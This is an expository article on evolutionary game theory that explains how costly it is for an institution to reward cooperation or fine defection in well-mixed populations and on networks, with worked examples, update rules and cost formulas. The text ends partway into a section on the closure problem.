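# Incentives for cooperation on networks: what can be calculated, and why general results are scarce

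## What is the problem of buying cooperation on a network?

Evolutionary game theory uses mathematics to study how behaviour spreads through a population when more successful individuals have more imitators or offspring. Much of it concerns cooperation, in which one individual makes a sacrifice that benefits another by more than the individual loses. In the simplest models cooperation dies out, because individuals who accept help and give none do better than those who cooperate. A government, regulator or conservation agency can change this by paying those who cooperate or fining those who do not, but it must cover the cost of doing so. Researchers can calculate the cheapest such scheme for a well-mixed population, in which every pair of individuals is equally likely to interact. For a structured population, in which individuals interact only with their neighbours on a network, researchers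 can calculate the cheapest scheme only in special cases and otherwise use approximations or simulations.

### The games

The donation game is the simplest form of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players either cooperates, paying a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, or defects, paying and giving nothing. The benefit is larger than the cost. A player's payoff is then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
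|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | b − c | −c |
| Player defects | b | 0 |

Defecting earns c more in either column. Yet two cooperators get b − c each and two defectors get nothing, which is the dilemma.

The public goods game extends this to groups. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) analyses a version in which each of n members may put c into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor r, between 1 and n, and all n members share it equally, whether or not they contributed. A contributor gets back only rc/n from its own contribution, which is less than c, so a member earns more by not contributing, even though everyone would gain (r − 1)c if all contributed. On a network the groups overlap. In *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024), a player with k neighbours belongs to 1 + k groups, one centred on itself and one centred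 on each neighbour.

Simulation studies often use a simplified prisoner's dilemma with payoffs b, 1, 0, 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets b, two cooperators get 1 each, and every other payoff is 0. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (Szabó and Tőke, 1998) uses this version, as does *Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies* (Han, Lynch and colleagues, 2018), with b between 1 and 2. It is usually called the "weak" prisoner's dilemma, because either choice gives a player 0 against a defector. Here b is the temptation to defect, so a larger b hurts cooperation, whereas in the donation game a larger b helps it. Numbers from the two kinds of study therefore cannot be compared directly.

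### How strategies spread

Nobody in these models works out a best move. Players carry a strategy, collect payoffs from their neighbours, and now and then a strategy replaces another. Whether this happens by reproduction or by imitation makes no difference to the mathematics. What matters is how strongly payoffs affect it. A common formula sets a player's fitness to

f = 1 − w + wπ,

where π is the payoff and w, between 0 and 1, is the selection intensity. At w = 0 payoffs are irrelevant, and at w = 1 fitness is the payoff itself. Most analytical results assume weak selection, with w close to 0. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, justify this on the ground that any one game is only one of many influences on an individual's success. That is reasonable for a minor habit and less so for a livelihood.

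Copying cannot bring back a strategy that has vanished, so a finite population without mutation ends up all cooperators or all defectors. The fixation probability is the chance that a strategy starting from one individual takes over the whole population. If payoffs did not matter, this chance would be 1/N in a population of N individuals, and theorists say that selection favours cooperation when a lone cooperator's chance is greater than 1/N. The margins are small, so Ohtsuki and colleagues ran a million simulations for each setting to measure them. When mutants appear only rarely, fixation probabilities also determine the long-run level of cooperation. If ρ_C is the chance that one cooperator takes over a population of defectors, and ρ_D the chance of the reverse, the population cooperates for a fraction ρ_C / (ρ_C + ρ_D) of the time.

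### Four update rules, on a ring of six

An update rule specifies who replaces whom. Four are standard, and a small example shows how they differ. Six players, numbered 1 to 6, are arranged in a ring, so each has two neighbours. Players 1, 2 and 3 cooperate, and players 4, 5 and 6 defect. Let b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1. Player 3 helps two neighbours and receives help from one, so its payoff is 1 and its fitness is 1.0. Player 2, between two cooperators, has payoff 4 and fitness 1.3. Player 4, the defector next to player 3, has payoff 3 and fitness 1.2. Player 5, between two defectors, has payoff 0 and fitness 0.9.

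Under *death-birth* updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. If player 4 dies, players 3 and 5 compete, and a cooperator takes the place with probability 1.0/1.9, or about 0.53. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) point out in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* that the same step can describe social learning, in which a random person decides to change strategy and picks among the neighbours' strategies, favouring the successful ones.

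*Birth-death* updating reverses the order. One player from the whole population reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. The six fitnesses add up to 6.6, so player 3 reproduces with probability 1.0/6.6, about 0.15, and its offspring then replaces player 4 with probability 1/2.

With *imitation* updating, a randomly chosen player either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, again with probability proportional to fitness. Player 4's own fitness of 1.2 now counts alongside its neighbours' 1.0 and 0.9, so its chance of becoming a cooperator drops to 1.0/3.1, about 0.32.

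Under *pairwise comparison* a random player looks at just one random neighbour. It copies that neighbour with a probability that physicists call the Fermi function, stated for networks in *Asymmetric evolutionary games* (2015):

1 / (1 + exp[β(π_own − π_neighbour)]).

Here β is the selection intensity. At β = 0 the player copies its neighbour with probability 1/2, and at very large β it nearly always copies a neighbour with a higher payoff and almost never one with a lower payoff. Many simulation papers write 1/K for β and call K the noise. With β = 0.1, player 4 copies player 3 with probability 1/(1 + e^0.2), about 0.45, when it compares itself with player 3.

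The border between players 3 and 4 can move either way. Counting the chance that the relevant player comes up at all, the probabilities per step are:

| Update rule | Player 4 turns cooperator | Player 3 turns defector |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 0.088 | 0.080 |
| Birth-death | 0.076 | 0.091 |
| Imitation | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.038 | 0.046 |

Of death-birth, birth-death and pairwise comparison updating, only death-birth favours the cooperators. Under that rule player 3 competes against player 5, which receives no benefit because it has no cooperating neighbour. Under the other two rules player 3 competes against player 4, which receives b from player 3. Imitation falls between these cases and favours cooperation on a ring once b/c exceeds 4. This threshold is an example of the benefit-to-cost rules that hold on networks more widely.

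In a well-mixed population, the death-birth, birth-death and imitation rules give almost the same dynamics, so this sensitivity to the update rule comes from the network. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, find the sensitivity troubling because no natural population alternates strictly between one birth and one death, and modellers impose the order for convenience. Their objection is fair, and it applies equally to any incentive whose calculated size depends on the rule.

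Simulations add further variants. In the main model of Han and colleagues, all players update at once, each copying its highest-scoring neighbour with no randomness. Han and colleagues also repeated their work with the Fermi function and report that their conclusions held. Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, warn that simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating produce fundamentally different spatial patterns.

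### The networks

A node's degree, k, is its number of neighbours. In a regular network, such as a ring or a square lattice, all nodes have the same degree. Each node in a square lattice has four neighbours, or eight if diagonals count. Modellers usually join opposite edges of the lattice so that no player sits on a boundary.

Lattices have many short loops and long average distances between nodes. Random networks, whose links join nodes picked by chance, have few short loops and short distances, with the average distance growing only with the logarithm of the population size. A small-world network has the short loops of a lattice and the short distances of a random network. The standard way to build one is to start with a ring on which each node also has links to its next-nearest neighbours, then move one end of a few links to random nodes. According to Szabó and Fáth, rewiring little more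 than one link in a hundred is enough to make distances short, while most of a node's neighbours remain as closely linked to one another as before.

In a scale-free network, most nodes have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many. The usual construction adds nodes one at a time, and each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. The share of nodes with k neighbours then falls off roughly as 1/k³, slowly enough for very large hubs to occur. Hubs matter for incentives because a change in one hub's strategy affects a large part of the population.

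### Who pays, and in what form

An incentive can come from an outside institution that bears the cost, or from the players at their own expense, in which case it can die out. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models a "social punisher", who cooperates and also pays a fee ε to reduce the payoff of a defector it meets. In a well-mixed population, the punisher earns less than an ordinary cooperator by ε times the share of defectors, so the gap shrinks as cooperation spreads. A "social rewarder", who pays to raise other cooperators' payoffs, earns less than an ordinary cooperator by its own fee times the share of cooperators, so its gap grows as cooperation spreads. An institution has no such disadvantage because it does not compete with the players.

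An institution can encourage cooperation by raising cooperators' payoffs with rewards or lowering defectors' payoffs with fines. Under pairwise comparison, a reward of θ and a fine of θ have the same effect on who copies whom, because each shifts the payoff difference between a cooperator and a defector by θ. But with i cooperators among N players, rewarding all the cooperators costs iθ and fining all the defectors costs (N − i)θ, if both tools are equally efficient. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) therefore has the institution use whichever is cheaper at the time, which means rewards while cooperators are scarce and fines once defectors are.

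Exclusion bars defectors from a group, an interaction or a shared benefit. It changes who takes part, whereas a reward or fine changes the payoff from taking part.

### The cost problem

An institution has to decide whom to pay, how much and when. Let x_i(t) equal 1 if player i cooperates at time t and 0 if not, and let θ_i(t) be the amount the institution spends on player i at that time. The task is to choose the payments so as to

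minimise E[ Σ_t Σ_i θ_i(t) ], subject to E[ (1/N) Σ_i x_i ] ≥ p*,

where E denotes an expected value over all the chance events in the updating and p* is the share of cooperation that the institution wants in the long run. A scheme that solves this is a cost-optimal incentive. Fines fit the same formula, with θ_i(t) as the cost of imposing them.

No one solves the problem in this generality. Duong and Han reduce it to choosing a single number by assuming that the institution pays every cooperator the same θ in every round. They then minimise the expected total cost E(θ) over all θ ≥ θ₀, where θ₀ is the smallest reward that meets the target. Other work relaxes part of this assumption by letting the institution choose when to pay or whom to pay. In *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (2024), the institution pays only while the number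 of cooperators is below a threshold. Han and colleagues compare that policy with one that pays a cooperator only if few of its neighbours cooperate. Cimpeanu, Han and Santos (2019), in *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks*, ask whether paying only the well-connected cooperators is enough. The choice of whom to pay in these last two policies hardly arises in a well-mixed population, where every cooperator's position is the same.

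### Choices that differ between papers

Two papers that look for the cheapest incentive may define cost differently. Duong and Han use a linear cost, so doubling the reward doubles the cost per round. *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a quadratic cost. If p is the share of players who receive the incentive μ, the cost accumulates at the rate (kNpμ)²/2, so doubling the incentive quadruples that rate. This penalises short, intense campaigns and pushes the optimum towards moderate payments over a longer period. A linear cost has no such penalty, so an optimum under one definition need not be an optimum under the other.

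The factor k appears in that formula because Wang and colleagues pay per interaction, so a cooperator with four neighbours collects the reward four times. Han and colleagues pay per person. On a regular network, the difference is only a change of units. On a scale-free network, paying per interaction gives a hub with fifty neighbours twenty-five times as much as a node with two, so it favours hubs even if no one intended that.

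Models also differ in whether they add up or average what a player earns from its neighbours. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* (2013) compares the two on a star, a hub joined to N leaves that have no other links. When the hub cooperates, each leaf gains b under either convention, but the hub loses c per leaf if payoffs are added and only c/N per leaf if they are averaged. When a leaf cooperates, it loses c under either convention, but the hub gains b if payoffs are added and only b/N if they are averaged. Averaging makes cooperation harder overall. *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* divides a player's summed payoff by k^d, where k is its number of neighbours, so that d = 0 gives the sum and d = 1 the average. Simulated cooperation falls steadily as d rises from 0 to 1, at every level of temptation tried. Part of the well-known advantage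 of scale-free networks for cooperation therefore depends on adding payoffs rather than averaging them.

The targets differ as well. Wang and colleagues start from a given share of cooperators and end the calculation when the population reaches the desired level, however long that takes. Duong and Han allow defectors to reappear by mutation after cooperation has taken over, so their institution may have to pay again.

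## Why can the cheapest incentive be computed when everyone meets everyone?

In a well-mixed population, only the number of cooperators matters, not which players cooperate. A population of 100 therefore has just 101 possible states, from no cooperators to 100. If only one player can change strategy at a time, the number of cooperators changes by at most one per step. *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation* (Han and Tran-Thanh, 2018) set up the cost problem on this chain of states and studied it numerically. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) derived formulas for it.

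### The same odds in every state

Suppose that i of the N players cooperate and that everyone plays the donation game with everyone else. A cooperator has i − 1 cooperating partners and a defector has i, so their average payoffs are

Π_C = (i − 1)b/(N − 1) − c and Π_D = ib/(N − 1).

The difference is

δ = Π_C − Π_D = −(c + b/(N − 1)).

A cooperator is worse off than a defector by the cost c, plus b/(N − 1) because it cannot receive its own help. This gap does not depend on i, so it is the same whether cooperators are rare or common. The public goods game also has a constant gap, −c(1 − r(N − n)/(n(N − 1))).

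Now let an institution pay θ to every cooperator, which changes the gap to δ + θ. Under pairwise comparison, the number of cooperators rises by one with probability

(i(N − i)/N²) × 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = β(θ + δ),

and falls by one with the same expression in which e^x replaces e^(−x). The first factor is the chance of picking a defector to update and a cooperator for it to look at. The reverse pairing is equally likely. Dividing one probability by the other leaves e^x. Whenever the number of cooperators changes, then, the odds that it goes up are e^x to 1, in every state. The only thing that varies is the wait for a change, which averages N²/(i(N − i)) steps and is longest when one strategy is rare.

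This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler bets one coin at a time at fixed odds until either the gambler or the opponent has all the money. It has an exact solution, and the rest of the theory builds on it.

### The smallest reward that meets a target

For cooperators to take over from a single player, the chain must climb N − 1 steps, and for defectors to do so it must descend N − 1 steps. The two fixation probabilities therefore stand in the ratio

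ρ_C/ρ_D = e^((N − 1)x).

Requiring the long-run level of cooperation, ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D), to be at least ω, and solving for θ, gives the smallest sufficient reward:

θ₀ = log(ω/(1 − ω))/((N − 1)β) − δ.

The term −δ cancels the cooperators' disadvantage, and cancelling it is enough to secure cooperation half the time. The logarithm is the extra incentive needed to reach a target above one half.

Take N = 100, b = 2, c = 1 and a target of 99% cooperation. Then δ is about −1.02 and log(99) is about 4.60. At β = 0.1 the surcharge is 4.60/9.9, or 0.46, and θ₀ is about 1.48. At β = 1 the surcharge is only 0.05, and θ₀ is about 1.07. Players who respond more strongly to payoffs need a smaller reward. (Duong and Han's text has θ₀ rising with β for targets above one half, but their formula gives the opposite.)

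At this reward, with β = 0.1, a lone cooperator takes over only about 4.6% of the time and a lone defector about 0.05%. The 99% comes from the ratio of these two probabilities.

### What the scheme costs

The institution pays iθ in each step in which there are i cooperators, so its expected bill depends on how many steps the population spends in each state. Duong and Han start the chain with one mutant, which is equally likely to be a cooperator among defectors or a defector among cooperators, and follow it until one strategy has taken over. The expected numbers of visits are entries in the inverse of a matrix with one row per mixed state. Because the odds are the same in every state, the rows follow a single pattern once the waiting times are factored out, and a known formula gives the inverse. Multiplying visits by payments and adding up yields

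E(θ) = (N²θ/2) × f(x)/g(x),

with

f(x) = (1 + e^x) × [H(1 + e^x + … + e^((N−2)x)) + Σ e^((N−1−j)x)/j],

g(x) = 1 + e^x + … + e^((N−1)x),

where the sum runs over j from 1 to N − 1 and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). For 100 players H is about 5.18.

The formula can be checked in the extreme case β = 0, where payoffs have no effect and x is 0. The expected number of visits to state i is then N²/(i(N − i)). Paying iθ on each visit costs an expected N²θ/(N − i), and summing over all states gives N²θH, which matches E(θ) at x = 0. For 100 players this is about 51,800θ.

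When β is very large and θ is above |δ|, every change favours cooperators. Starting from a lone cooperator, the population passes through every state, at a cost of N²θH, while a lone defector disappears at the first change, at a cost of N²θ. The average of the two costs is (N²θ/2)(H + 1), or about 30,900θ, which again agrees with the formula. If θ is below |δ|, every change favours defectors and the average is (N²θ/2)(H + 1/(N − 1)), or about 25,900θ.

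The neutral case gives the cost of a fixed reward, not the cost of reaching a target. As β approaches 0, the reward needed to reach the target, θ₀, grows without limit because players barely respond to payoffs. At β = 0.001, the example already requires a reward of about 47.

At θ = θ₀, x equals log(ω/(1 − ω))/(N − 1) for every β, so the expected number of individual payments doesn't depend on β either. In the example it is about 52,000. The total cost, in units of c, is about 77,200 at β = 0.1 and 55,500 at β = 1. For a given reward, the cost grows roughly as N² log N, so doubling the population more than quadruples the cost.

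These totals exclude spending while everyone cooperates, because the sum covers only mixed populations. An institution that could not suspend its payments between mutations would also pay Nθ per step while everyone cooperates, and with rare mutations that would be most of its budget.

### When a larger reward costs less

Duong and Han prove that below a critical selection intensity β*, the cheapest reward that meets the target is the smallest one. Above β*, the total cost rises with the reward, then falls, then rises again, so a larger reward can cost less than the smallest one that meets the target. They call the change at β* a phase transition.

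When θ barely exceeds |δ|, the population is close to balance, so the number of cooperators drifts up and down while the institution keeps paying. A larger reward costs more per payment but ends the drift sooner. If selection is weak, a slightly larger reward hardly shortens the drift, so it raises the total cost. If selection is strong, the time saved can outweigh the higher cost per payment.

In the example β* is about 2.9, so the smallest sufficient reward is also the cheapest at β = 0.1 and β = 1, but not at β = 5. At β = 5, the smallest sufficient reward is 1.03 and costs about 53,600 in total, while a reward of 1.34 costs about 48,900. The larger reward costs less in total because the institution makes 30% fewer payments, though each is 30% larger. The larger reward also produces almost complete cooperation, compared with 99% for the smaller one.

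The effect is easiest to verify for three players, where the cost formula shortens to

E(θ) = (9θ/4) × (5 + (4u − 1)/(1 + u + u²)), with u = e^x.

Duong and Han work through this case with b = 1.8, c = 1 and β = 10, well above its critical value of 5.75. The cost has a local minimum of 25.61 at a reward of 2.16, and the best choice depends on the target:

| Target cooperation | Smallest sufficient reward | Its total cost | Cheapest reward |
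|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.85 | 23.60 | 1.85 |
| 70% | 1.94 | 26.45 | 2.16 |
| 99.9999% | 2.59 | above 25.61 | 2.59 |

A reward of 2.16 is too small to meet the last target. The planner therefore needs only to compute θ₀, find the local minimum if there is one, and, if it lies above θ₀, compare the costs at the two values.

The critical intensity is β* = F*/|δ|, where F* depends only on the population size and the type of incentive. For rewards, F* is 10.93 with three players, 6.65 with four and 3.15 with fifty. Duong and Han prove that β* exists for every population size N, and that above it the cost curve turns at least twice. The procedure works only if the curve turns exactly twice, which depends on the number of positive roots of a polynomial of degree 4N − 6. They checked by computer that it does so for populations of up to 100, and conjecture that it does for all sizes.

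### Rewards, fines or both

Fines have the same effect on the odds as rewards of the same size, but Duong and Han prove that rewards are cheaper when θ is below |δ| and more expensive when θ is above it. Under weak enough selection, the cheapest choice of θ is θ₀, which exceeds |δ| exactly when the target exceeds 50%. Rewards are therefore cheaper for targets below 50%, and fines are cheaper for targets above it.

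In the worked example this rule seems hardly worth following. At β = 0.1, fines cost about 75,300 against 77,200 for rewards. But the near-tie comes from the assumption that the first mutant is equally likely to be of either kind. As Duong, Durbac and Han (2023), in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, acknowledge, a population that cooperates 99% of the time will mostly produce lone defectors among cooperators. They give the corrected weights, which are simply the long-run shares of time, but leave the corrected cost for later work. Applying the weights to the example changes the comparison completely:

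| First mutant | Cost of rewards | Cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator or defector, equally likely | 77,200 | 75,300 |
| Defector 99% of the time | 93,000 | 9,700 |

With one defector among 99 cooperators, an institution that punishes defectors has to fine one person, while one that rewards cooperators has to reward 99. Duong and colleagues argue that equal weights suit an intermediate period, long enough for one strategy to take over but too short for the next mutant to appear. The second row applies to an institution that wants to maintain cooperation indefinitely.

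Their 2023 paper is mainly about a hybrid scheme, which uses whichever tool is cheaper at each moment and so never costs more than rewards alone or fines alone. With equally efficient tools and 100 players, the hybrid scheme lowers the neutral cost from about 51,800θ to 13,800θ, because most of the spending on rewards occurs when nearly everyone already cooperates, which is when the hybrid scheme uses fines instead. Its cost also grows only as N², without the logarithmic factor. The advantage disappears only if one tool is at least N − 1 times as efficient as the other, because the institution then always uses that tool.

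The hybrid scheme also has a phase transition. With three players, b = 2 and c = 1, it occurs at β = 3.67, compared with 5.46 for rewards alone. Duong and colleagues prove that the transition exists when the two tools are equally efficient, but they have only numerical evidence for when their efficiencies differ.

### Paying only while cooperators are scarce

An institution might also save money by paying only while there are at most t cooperators. The chain then has favourable odds in t of its N − 1 mixed states, and the smallest sufficient reward becomes

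θ₀ = (1/t) × [log(ω/(1 − ω))/β − (N − 1)δ].

Setting t = N − 1 gives the earlier formula. With a lower threshold, rewards are paid in fewer states, and each reward is proportionally larger. Han and Tran-Thanh found that a wide range of thresholds costs less than paying at all times.

Proofs exist only for the extreme case t = 1, where the institution pays only a lone cooperator. *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* proves that the total cost then always rises with the reward, at any selection intensity, so θ₀ is the cheapest choice. However, no institution would want to use this scheme in a large population. In the example with β = 0.1, it requires a reward of about 147. With that reward, a lone cooperator is nearly always joined by a second, but then the payments stop and the number of cooperators usually falls back to one. Starting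 from a lone cooperator, the chain returns to that state about 200,000 times before the population is all cooperators or all defectors, and the expected total cost is about 1.7 billion, compared with 77,200 for paying at all times. The same paper proves that for any fixed reward above |δ|, this cost grows without bound as selection strengthens.

The evidence for the useful thresholds, which lie between the extremes, is numerical. In populations of three and four, the cost rose steadily with the reward for every t below N − 1, but not for t = N − 1. Duong and colleagues conjecture that every population size has a critical threshold at or below which no phase transition occurs, but they have not proved it.

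### Games in which the gap varies

Almost all of these proofs depend on the payoff gap being constant. An exception is the proof that a hybrid scheme costs no more than either tool alone. It compares the costs state by state and holds for any gap.

A general two-player game has four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S and T for a cooperator and a defector who meet. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, show that with j cooperators the gap is

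δ_j = [(N − j)(S − P) + j(R − T) + P − R]/(N − 1),

which is constant only if R + P = S + T. The donation game meets this condition. The weak prisoner's dilemma does not, since R + P is 1 and S + T is b. The standard formulas thus fail for the game that simulators most often use, even before anyone adds a network.

They also analyse the collective-risk game, a common model of climate negotiations. Each member of a group may give up part of an endowment, and if too few contribute, everyone risks losing what they have left. The gap varies in this game because a contribution matters most when the group is one contributor short of the required number.

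The formula for the smallest sufficient reward, θ₀, still holds after this change if the average gap replaces δ, because the ratio of fixation probabilities is a product of the odds in each state and so depends only on the sum of the gaps. The cost formula no longer holds, because it needs the number of visits to each state separately, and the matrix has no convenient inverse when the odds differ in every row. Duong and colleagues derive the cost as β approaches 0 for all these games, and as β becomes very large for the collective-risk game and some versions of the prisoner's dilemma. For intermediate selection they rely on numerical calculations, which again show a phase transition.

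The other assumption the formulas need is that mutations are rare. If new mutants appear before the last one has taken over or died out, the population is often mixed, and the two fixation probabilities no longer determine how much it cooperates. The 2024 paper on thresholds examines higher mutation rates only numerically, in populations of six. Researchers also tend to use numerical methods when there are more than two strategies. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) divide a fixed budget among players with eight possible strategies and report only computed results.

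A planner can still calculate the cost numerically for a particular well-mixed population. With two strategies and rare mutation, the expected numbers of visits to each state solve N − 1 linear equations, each involving only a state and its immediate neighbouring states. For a population of 100, a computer can quickly solve the 99 equations for any payoffs. These cases lack a formula from which to prove how the cost behaves. On a network, even numerical calculation is more limited, because the state depends on which individuals cooperate as well as how many.

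## What does a network change, and why do the simple equations stop working?

On a network, cooperators can survive without payment, unlike in a well-mixed population. Players copy their neighbours, so cooperators cluster together and receive a disproportionate share of the help. Researchers call this network reciprocity. It could reduce the amount an institution needs to spend, but it also makes the effect of a payment depend on how cooperators and defectors are arranged on the network.

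### Clusters on a lattice

Martin Nowak and Robert May gave the best-known demonstration in 1992. They placed players on a square lattice with eight neighbours each and used the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which b is the temptation to defect. All players updated at once, each copying the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. Szabó and Fáth describe the case of a single defector among cooperators. With b = 1.1, the defector earns 8.8 and its neighbours earn 7, so all eight copy it. But the nine defectors now mostly play against each other. Those at the corners of the block earn 5.5, those in the middle of its sides earn 3.3, and the central one earns nothing, while some cooperators just outside earn 7. All the defectors except the central one return to cooperation, and the cycle repeats. Defection never spreads further as long as b is below 7/5.

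Cooperators on a straight border can also advance if b is below 5/3. A cooperator in the front row has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while the defector opposite has three and earns 3b. Between 5/3 and 8/3 the border does not move, because the front-row cooperators can also copy the row behind them, whose members earn 8. A lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears, so cooperation needs compact groups.

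These results depend heavily on the absence of chance. When players update one at a time using the Fermi function, the borders become ragged, which helps defectors. On a lattice with four neighbours and noise K = 0.4, cooperators die out once b exceeds about 1.07. As the noise becomes very small or very large, that limit falls to 1. Cooperation therefore does best with moderate noise, but even then it survives on the lattice only when the temptation to defect is slight.

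### The rule b/c > k

For the donation game, Ohtsuki and colleagues found a simple condition. On a regular network with death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k.

They derived it by pair approximation, for weak selection and a population much larger than k.

The rule comes from comparing a cooperator and a defector that are competing for the place of a player who has died. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Because copying puts players of the same type next to each other, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among those neighbours than the defector has, and so receives b more. It also loses ck by helping all k of its neighbours, so it has the higher payoff if b exceeds ck. Having more neighbours makes cooperation harder because the loss grows with k, while the gain from one extra helper stays the same.

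Under birth-death updating, a cooperator at a border competes directly with the defector it helps. That help cancels the advantage the cooperator gets from having one extra helper, and helping lowers only the cooperator's payoff, so selection never favours cooperation. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) shows that this holds for every initial arrangement of cooperators.

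*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* extends the comparison to networks with links of unequal strength, provided that every player's links have the same total strength. Under birth-death updating, the condition for cooperation is

−(N − 1)c − b > 0,

which no positive b and c can meet. The left-hand side is N − 1 times the payoff gap in a well-mixed population, so the network makes no difference at all. The same work also considers rules in which fitness affects who dies instead of who reproduces. Structure helps if fitness counts in the second of the two events, when neighbours compete with one another, and not if it counts in the first, when the whole population competes. The order of birth and death, which troubled Zukewich and colleagues, therefore matters because it determines who competes with whom.

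Even under death-birth updating, the rule is only approximate. In simulations with 100 and 500 players, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that b/c had to exceed k by some margin, smaller in the larger population. They also tested the rule on irregular networks, using the average degree for k, and found that it fit scale-free networks somewhat less well. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) showed that the average degree can be badly misleading. A star has an average degree just below 2, yet when payoffs are averaged, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation on it. They also found six-player networks with identical lists of degrees but different b/c thresholds.

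### Hubs

Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported in 2005 that cooperation remained common on scale-free networks at every level of temptation they tried, including levels far above those at which it dies out on a lattice. Players in their networks had four neighbours on average.

Szabó and Fáth explain the mechanism with two neighbouring hubs, one cooperating and one defecting. Each has 49 other neighbours, about half of whom cooperate at first. With b = 1.5, the defecting hub earns about 38 and the cooperating hub about 25. Both earn far more than their less connected neighbours, who therefore tend to copy them. The defecting hub ends up among defectors and loses its income, while the cooperating hub gains cooperating neighbours. Eventually the cooperating hub earns more, and the defecting hub copies it. When researchers removed the links between hubs, cooperation collapsed.

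This only works if players add up their payoffs, because a hub's high payoff comes from having many neighbours. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* finds that selection favours cooperation on a very large star when b/c exceeds 3 if payoffs are added, but never if they are averaged. *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2007) finds that with averaging, cooperators still reach the hubs but keep losing them to defectors, and the players with the fewest neighbours determine the outcome.

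The effect of adding links is less settled. In *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014), a higher average degree reduces cooperation when payoffs are added and increases it when they are averaged. Santos and colleagues had found that a higher average degree increases cooperation when payoffs are added. The 2014 simulations began with only a few cooperators, which may explain the disagreement.

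Having hubs does not guarantee cooperation. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) concludes that whether the hubs cooperate matters more than how many hubs there are. Two populations on the same network, with the same number of cooperators, can therefore have quite different prospects for cooperation, depending on whether the cooperators are at the hubs.

### Three cooperators on a ring of six

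A ring of six is small enough to show this exactly. Let b = 2 and c = 1, and let three players cooperate. To allow comparison with a well-mixed population, average each player's payoff over its two neighbours, so that a player receives b times the share of its neighbours who cooperate and pays c if it cooperates itself. There are 20 ways to place the three cooperators, and apart from rotations and reflections they come in three kinds:

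| Position of the cooperators | Ways to place them | Cooperator–defector links | Average cooperator | Average defector | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three adjacent | 6 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Two adjacent, one apart | 12 | 4 | −1/3 | 4/3 | −5/3 |
| Alternating with defectors | 2 | 6 | −1 | 2 | −3 |

In a well-mixed group of six, the gap is −(c + b/5) = −1.4, wherever the cooperators are. The ring's gap has the same average over all 20 placements, so the well-mixed formula would be right on average if the ring's members changed places at random before every game. But players who copy their neighbours produce some arrangements far more often than others.

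Suppose an institution pays every cooperator a reward of 2 and players update by pairwise comparison with β = 1. The state can change only when a cooperator and a neighbouring defector compare payoffs. When the three cooperators are adjacent, the cooperator at each border earns 0 before the reward and the defector beside it earns 1. The reward puts the cooperator 1 ahead, so the odds are e to 1, about 2.7 to 1, that the next change adds a cooperator. When cooperators and defectors alternate, each cooperator earns −1 before the reward and each defector earns 2. The reward leaves the cooperators 1 behind, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that the next change removes a cooperator. The exact cost formula for well-mixed populations depends on the odds being the same in every state, but here they differ even between states with the same number of cooperators.

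### 2^100 configurations

A complete description of the population must therefore include each player's strategy. With two strategies and N players, there are 2^N configurations, which is 64 for the ring of six and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 players. A well-mixed population of 100 players has 101 states.

The same kind of calculation still works in principle. In *Exact numerical calculation of fixation probability and time on graphs*, Hindersin, Möller and colleagues (2015) write one linear equation for each configuration that contains both types and solve the equations by computer. Their mutants have a fixed fitness instead of playing a game, but the number of configurations is the same. The full table of transition probabilities takes 8.4 megabytes for 10 players and would take about 8,800 gigabytes for 20. Most entries are zero because only one player changes at a time, and storing only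 the nonzero entries reduces the 20-player table to about 168 megabytes. With this saving, Hindersin and colleagues solved networks of up to 23 players in a few minutes on a laptop. But each additional player doubles the number of equations. For 100 players, storing just one probability per configuration would take about 10³¹ bytes.

### The closure problem

On a network, the share of cooperators changes only where a cooperator and a defector are neighbours. A planner who cannot follow every configuration and wants to predict only this share therefore also needs the number of these mixed pairs, and a second equation for how that number changes.

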